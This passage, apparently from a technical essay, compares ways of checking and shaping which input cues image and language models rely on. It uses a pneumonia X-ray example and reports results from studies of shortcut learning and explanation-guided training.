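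| Model | Training hospitals | After the most harmful loss of one cue | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Marker | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Position | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Vote | 94.1% | 82.5% | 67.5% |

The policies would choose between these models as follows:

| Policy | What it rewards | Model it approves | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Vote | 67.5% |
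| Cue loss | Accuracy after the most harmful loss | Vote | 67.5% |
| Matched explanations | Explanations that point to the lesion | Lesion | 85% |
| Barred cues | Accuracy without the marker | Lesion | 85% |
| Choice of models | Cues that a radiologist accepts | Lesion | 85% |

The vote would do better than the lesion model in a different failure. If a machine at a training hospital began to blur the lungs until the lesion cue was useless, the lesion model's accuracy would fall to 50% while the vote's stayed at 85%. However, the diagnoses would then be based on patients' hospital and position, which few doctors would accept.

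### Rewarding outcomes only

This policy takes little work when testers already have labelled cases, and nobody has to decide what counts as a cue. Its result depends on where the cases come from. Testers using cases from the new hospital would approve the lesion model instead of the vote. Scoring each training hospital separately would also help, because the marker can't separate ill from healthy patients within one hospital.

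Outside cases can be hard to collect. Indiana supplied 3,807 X-rays, but only 39 showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse on Indiana's X-rays than on X-rays from that hospital, but with so few pneumonia cases, the comparison could have missed a moderate drop.

Recorded outcomes can also mislead. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model intended to prioritise care for pneumonia patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received better care. A test on the same records would support the model's rule, but a hospital that followed it might withdraw the care that had kept those patients from returning.

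Chang and Geng compared two ways of correcting language models' wrong answers to causal questions. With feedback only on the outcome, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its errors and GPT-5.2 corrected 25%. With a critique of their causal reasoning, they corrected 91% and 78%. But four other models corrected about 90% or more with outcome feedback alone, and models received critiques only on answers already known to be wrong. The experiment also changed answers within a conversation, not what a model learns in training. And a model's stated reasons don't necessarily show which cues it used.

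### Requiring accuracy to survive the loss of a cue

Testers can apply this policy by removing cues one at a time, and developers can prepare for it by hiding parts of the input during training. An experiment by Ross and colleagues shows how the test detects reliance on few cues. They combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours so that each set indicated the class. Their network's score fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements, even though 30 tumour measurements remained.

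The number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of cues. With ten cues, testers need 10 tests to remove each cue alone, 45 more to remove each pair, and 1,023 in total to remove every combination. They also have to identify the cues and find a way to remove each one without damaging the others.

Evidence for rewarding redundant, human-like cue use is mostly indirect. Training on partly masked pictures made ResNets more sensitive to both shape and texture, but those results came from familiar data. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) left random masking out of their comparison of training methods because it gives no control over what the network learns. A network trained with random masking could become more redundant by learning three hospital markers.

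A model that passes the test can still follow a misleading cue, as the Waterbirds network did. A test that reverses cues would catch this, but it would also penalise a model that sensibly relies on a cue that never reverses in practice.

### Training explanations to match human ones

Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this policy. People mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

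loss = classification loss + λ Σ<sub>n,d</sub> (*A*<sub>nd</sub> · *g*<sub>nd</sub>)².

Here *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if part *d* of example *n* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The slope *g*<sub>nd</sub> is how fast the sum of the network's log-probabilities over the classes changes with that part. Because the penalty squares the slope, an irrelevant pixel with a slope of 3 adds nine times as much to the penalty as one with a slope of 1.

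One experiment used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random in testing. The network scored 55%, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. Penalising sensitivity to the patch raised the score to 96%.

The annotations need not cover all the data. In a toy task with two valid rules, Ross and colleagues switched the network from one rule to the other by annotating about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data. When they included annotated examples in every training batch, 50 were enough. Some later methods choose which examples to annotate, and *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) annotated less than 20% of the training data this way. It also found that supervising explanations clearly improved accuracy for all but one of the network designs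 tested, though training ran without early stopping, which gave unguided networks more time to overfit to the shortcuts.

X-rays have been harder. Viviano and colleagues built two tasks in which an unstable cue matched the disease for 90% of training patients and was reversed in testing. The network had to detect an enlarged heart in one task, where the cue was the hospital, and pneumonia in the other, where the cue was the direction of the beam. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the overlap between the regions that influenced the network and those people had marked as relevant. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

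| Training method | Hospital reversed | View reversed | View unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 (0.40) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.17) |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 (0.38) | 0.21 (0.11) | 0.75 (0.16) |
| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.74 (0.57) | 0.49 (0.17) | 0.75 (0.16) |
| Pixels outside the marked region shuffled | 0.77 (0.38) | 0.56 (0.07) | 0.50 (0.07) |
| Internal activations matched with and without shuffling | 0.73 (0.62) | 0.68 (0.08) | 0.60 (0.13) |

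Higher overlap didn't reliably come with better accuracy. When the view was reversed, GradMask had the highest overlap but an AUC no better than chance, while matching activations gave the best AUC with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. The two methods that helped most in that test also hurt performance when there was no unstable cue to remove (last column). The samples were small and the shifts large, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

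A good explanation might not mean good cue use, for at least two reasons. First, a network could infer the patient's position from the lungs, an area people would mark as relevant. Second, a slope describes only the effect of small changes near a training example. If the network responds to a hospital token in a sharp step, the slope can be zero for almost every X-ray, even though removing the token would change the answer.

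### What the human explanations contribute

Even when explanation-based training improves accuracy, the human explanations may not be the reason. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined HINT and SCR, two methods for training models to answer questions about pictures. Both push a model to respond to the regions people consider relevant. The test used a data set in which the common answers to each kind of question differ between training and testing, so a model can't rely on the wording of the question.

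Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human annotations with their opposite, so that the model learned to use irrelevant regions, and then with random ones:

| Regions the training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The original model scored 40.1%, so all six versions gained about eight or nine points, and the differences between the annotations were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%, which made the model rely less on common answers. When the test set had the same common answers as the training set, this reduced accuracy from 64.4% to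 61.3%.

They then tried a penalty that used no annotations and pulled the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether right or wrong. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised accuracy on the shifted test to 48.9%. Similarly, most of AligNet's gain in one-shot accuracy remained in a control experiment without the human choices.

The human annotations had some effect on which regions the models used. But even with them, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

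*VisFIS* (2022) provides evidence that the choice of regions can matter. On artificial scenes, combining four training objectives raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8% to 43.8%. One of these objectives trains the model to answer from selected regions alone. By itself, it added 4.1 points with human-relevant regions and 2.3 with random ones. More than half of the 4.1-point gain didn't depend on choosing the right regions, but the rest apparently did.

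A newer study helps to explain the mixed results. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a coloured patch, a telling background or an overall colour tint as a shortcut. They compared methods that change the training pictures with methods that constrain the explanations:

- Training on additional pictures that showed only the clothing raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points when the shortcut became random.
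- Constraining the explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points, although the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 points.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks with only the clothing or only the shortcut visible, to check which the networks relied on. Training on clothing alone produced the clearest shift towards the clothing. It worked best when the shortcut was a patch or background, and less well when it was a tint, which also coloured the clothing. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the shifted test, so a developer without shifted data might gain less.

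They interpret the gap as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. That seems right for explanations based on slopes. Better methods may narrow the gap. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) also make the explanation robust during training, and report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods. For now, human annotations seem more useful for choosing a network's inputs than for shaping its explanations.

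### Barring known bad cues

This policy requires less work from people, because they have to identify only the bad cues. A developer can collect examples in which a bad cue doesn't predict the label, or weaken the parts of the network that respond to it.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), did the latter for skin lesions. In their data, half the pictures of benign lesions contained a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. Their method has four steps:

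1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the classifier's activations through many units, few of which are active at once.
2. Use labelled pictures to find the units whose activity correlates most with the presence of a bandage.
3. Set those units to zero.
4. Convert the result back into ordinary activations and pass it to the unchanged last layer.

With 100 labelled pictures, the new method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages from 33.5% to 74.9%. Retraining the last layer on the same pictures lowered accuracy to 20.6%, and it took 800 pictures to reach 73.0% that way. On the older AlexNet, however, the new method reached 58.9% with 800 pictures, while retraining the last layer reached 66.1%.

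The policy's main weakness is that it can miss cues nobody has listed. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces, none of the three cues they measured fully explained the networks' accuracy on familiar combinations, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* describes networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it and perform worse on X-rays without drains.

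In the X-ray example, an incomplete list of barred cues could change the decision. If the lesion cue were right for only 75% of patients and only the marker were barred, the policy would approve the position model, which scores 80% at the training hospitals but 50% at the new one. Suppressing a listed cue can also make a model rely more on another, as when a reward that penalised length made a language model more confident.

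Barring a cue can also discard useful information. Asthma does affect how dangerous pneumonia is, so removing it from the hospital model would have corrected the harmful rule, but the model's predictions would not have accounted for a real risk.

### Letting people choose among models

A developer can train several models to use different cues and choose between them afterwards. Ross and colleagues trained one model, penalised the next for using the parts of the input that had mattered most to the first, and repeated the process. In the toy task with two valid rules, the first two models each found one of the rules and the third did no better than guessing. The number of accurate models therefore roughly indicates how redundant the data are.

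The second model already recovered the ordinary accuracy on the digits with grey patches, although nobody had marked the patch as irrelevant. By the last round, some models had started using the patch again.

Teney and colleagues trained their models in parallel and shared most of the network among them, which reduced computation enough to run all their experiments on a laptop. They had no guarantee that any of the models would be robust. If they trained too few, one model might mix stable and unstable cues, and if they trained too many, several might each learn only part of a good solution.

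If a radiologist chooses between the models by looking at maps of their important regions, the policy has the same problems as explanation-based training. Testing the models on images with only the lesion or only the marker visible would be more informative. A labelled sample from the new hospital would also help. With 100 patients, half of them ill, the illustrative gap of 17.5 points between the lesion model and the vote is about three standard errors, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. But if only 1% of patients were ill, as at Indiana, finding 50 ill patients would take about 5,000 X-rays.

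### Objections to rewarding redundancy

A developer could satisfy a measure of redundancy by adding cues that carry no new information. Suppose a fifth X-ray model identifies the hospital from both the metal token and the image's contrast. Removing either cue leaves its accuracy at 90%, above the vote's 82.5%. It would therefore be approved under the cue-loss policy, even though its accuracy at the new hospital would be 50%.

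Testers can respond by grouping cues that share a cause and removing the whole group, or by changing the tests so that developers can't prepare for particular ones. Grouping works only as far as testers know which cues belong together. Since many parts of an X-ray show which hospital it came from, testing on data from another hospital would probably be a better check than removing more cues.

Aligned cue use doesn't require copying people's reliance on biased cues. A doctor who knows that a patient has come from intensive care may be quicker to see pneumonia on an X-ray, but might well reject the ward as a reason for that reading. Leaving people out doesn't remove bias. Scimeca and colleagues found that their networks favoured ethnicity as a cue in faces, and therefore conclude that people may have to intervene. People can still misjudge reasons, as they would have with the signs of a patient's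 sex in photographs of the retina.

A more serious difficulty is that some tasks have only one legitimate cue. In the X-ray example, only the lesion is direct evidence of pneumonia. Requiring a model to stay accurate without it means requiring a diagnosis from an X-ray that doesn't show the disease. It would be better to require the model to decline to answer. One of the training objectives in *VisFIS* does something similar by teaching the model to be uncertain when the relevant region is missing. This objective added 1.5 points on shifted data in *VisFIS* but rarely improved robustness in Dembinsky and colleagues' tests. A separate check of image quality may be more dependable.

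Redundant models can also be harder to explain, depending on how they combine their cues. When all the cues agree, a majority vote over three cues has 3 minimal sufficient subsets, one over five has 10, and one over seven has 35. A model in which any one of seven cues is enough has only seven single-cue subsets, which a person could check one by one. A reward for redundancy alone wouldn't favour the model that is easier to check.

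Replacing a bad cue with a good one can also make explanations less faithful. In Dembinsky and colleagues' test with a highly predictive background, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but all six explanation methods became less faithful to what the network did. An overseer who demanded both robust behaviour and faithful explanations might have rejected the better model.

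### When each policy is the better choice

- Rewarding outcomes only is the better choice when testers have enough trustworthy labelled cases from the places where people will use the model. They should score each place separately.
- Requiring accuracy to survive the loss of a cue suits systems whose inputs may fail, such as a car with several sensors. The cues should all be acceptable, and they should be more likely to go missing than to mislead.
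- Training with human explanations is worth its cost when people can mark the relevant part of the input and the likely shortcuts lie outside it. Developers should use the annotations to change the training inputs, and compare the result with random annotations.
- Barring cues works best when experience has already identified the bad ones and a small set of examples can separate them from the label. It is also the natural policy for cues that are unacceptable even if they are stable.
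- Training several models is most useful when the available data can't show which cue is right but an expert, or a small sample from the new setting, can.
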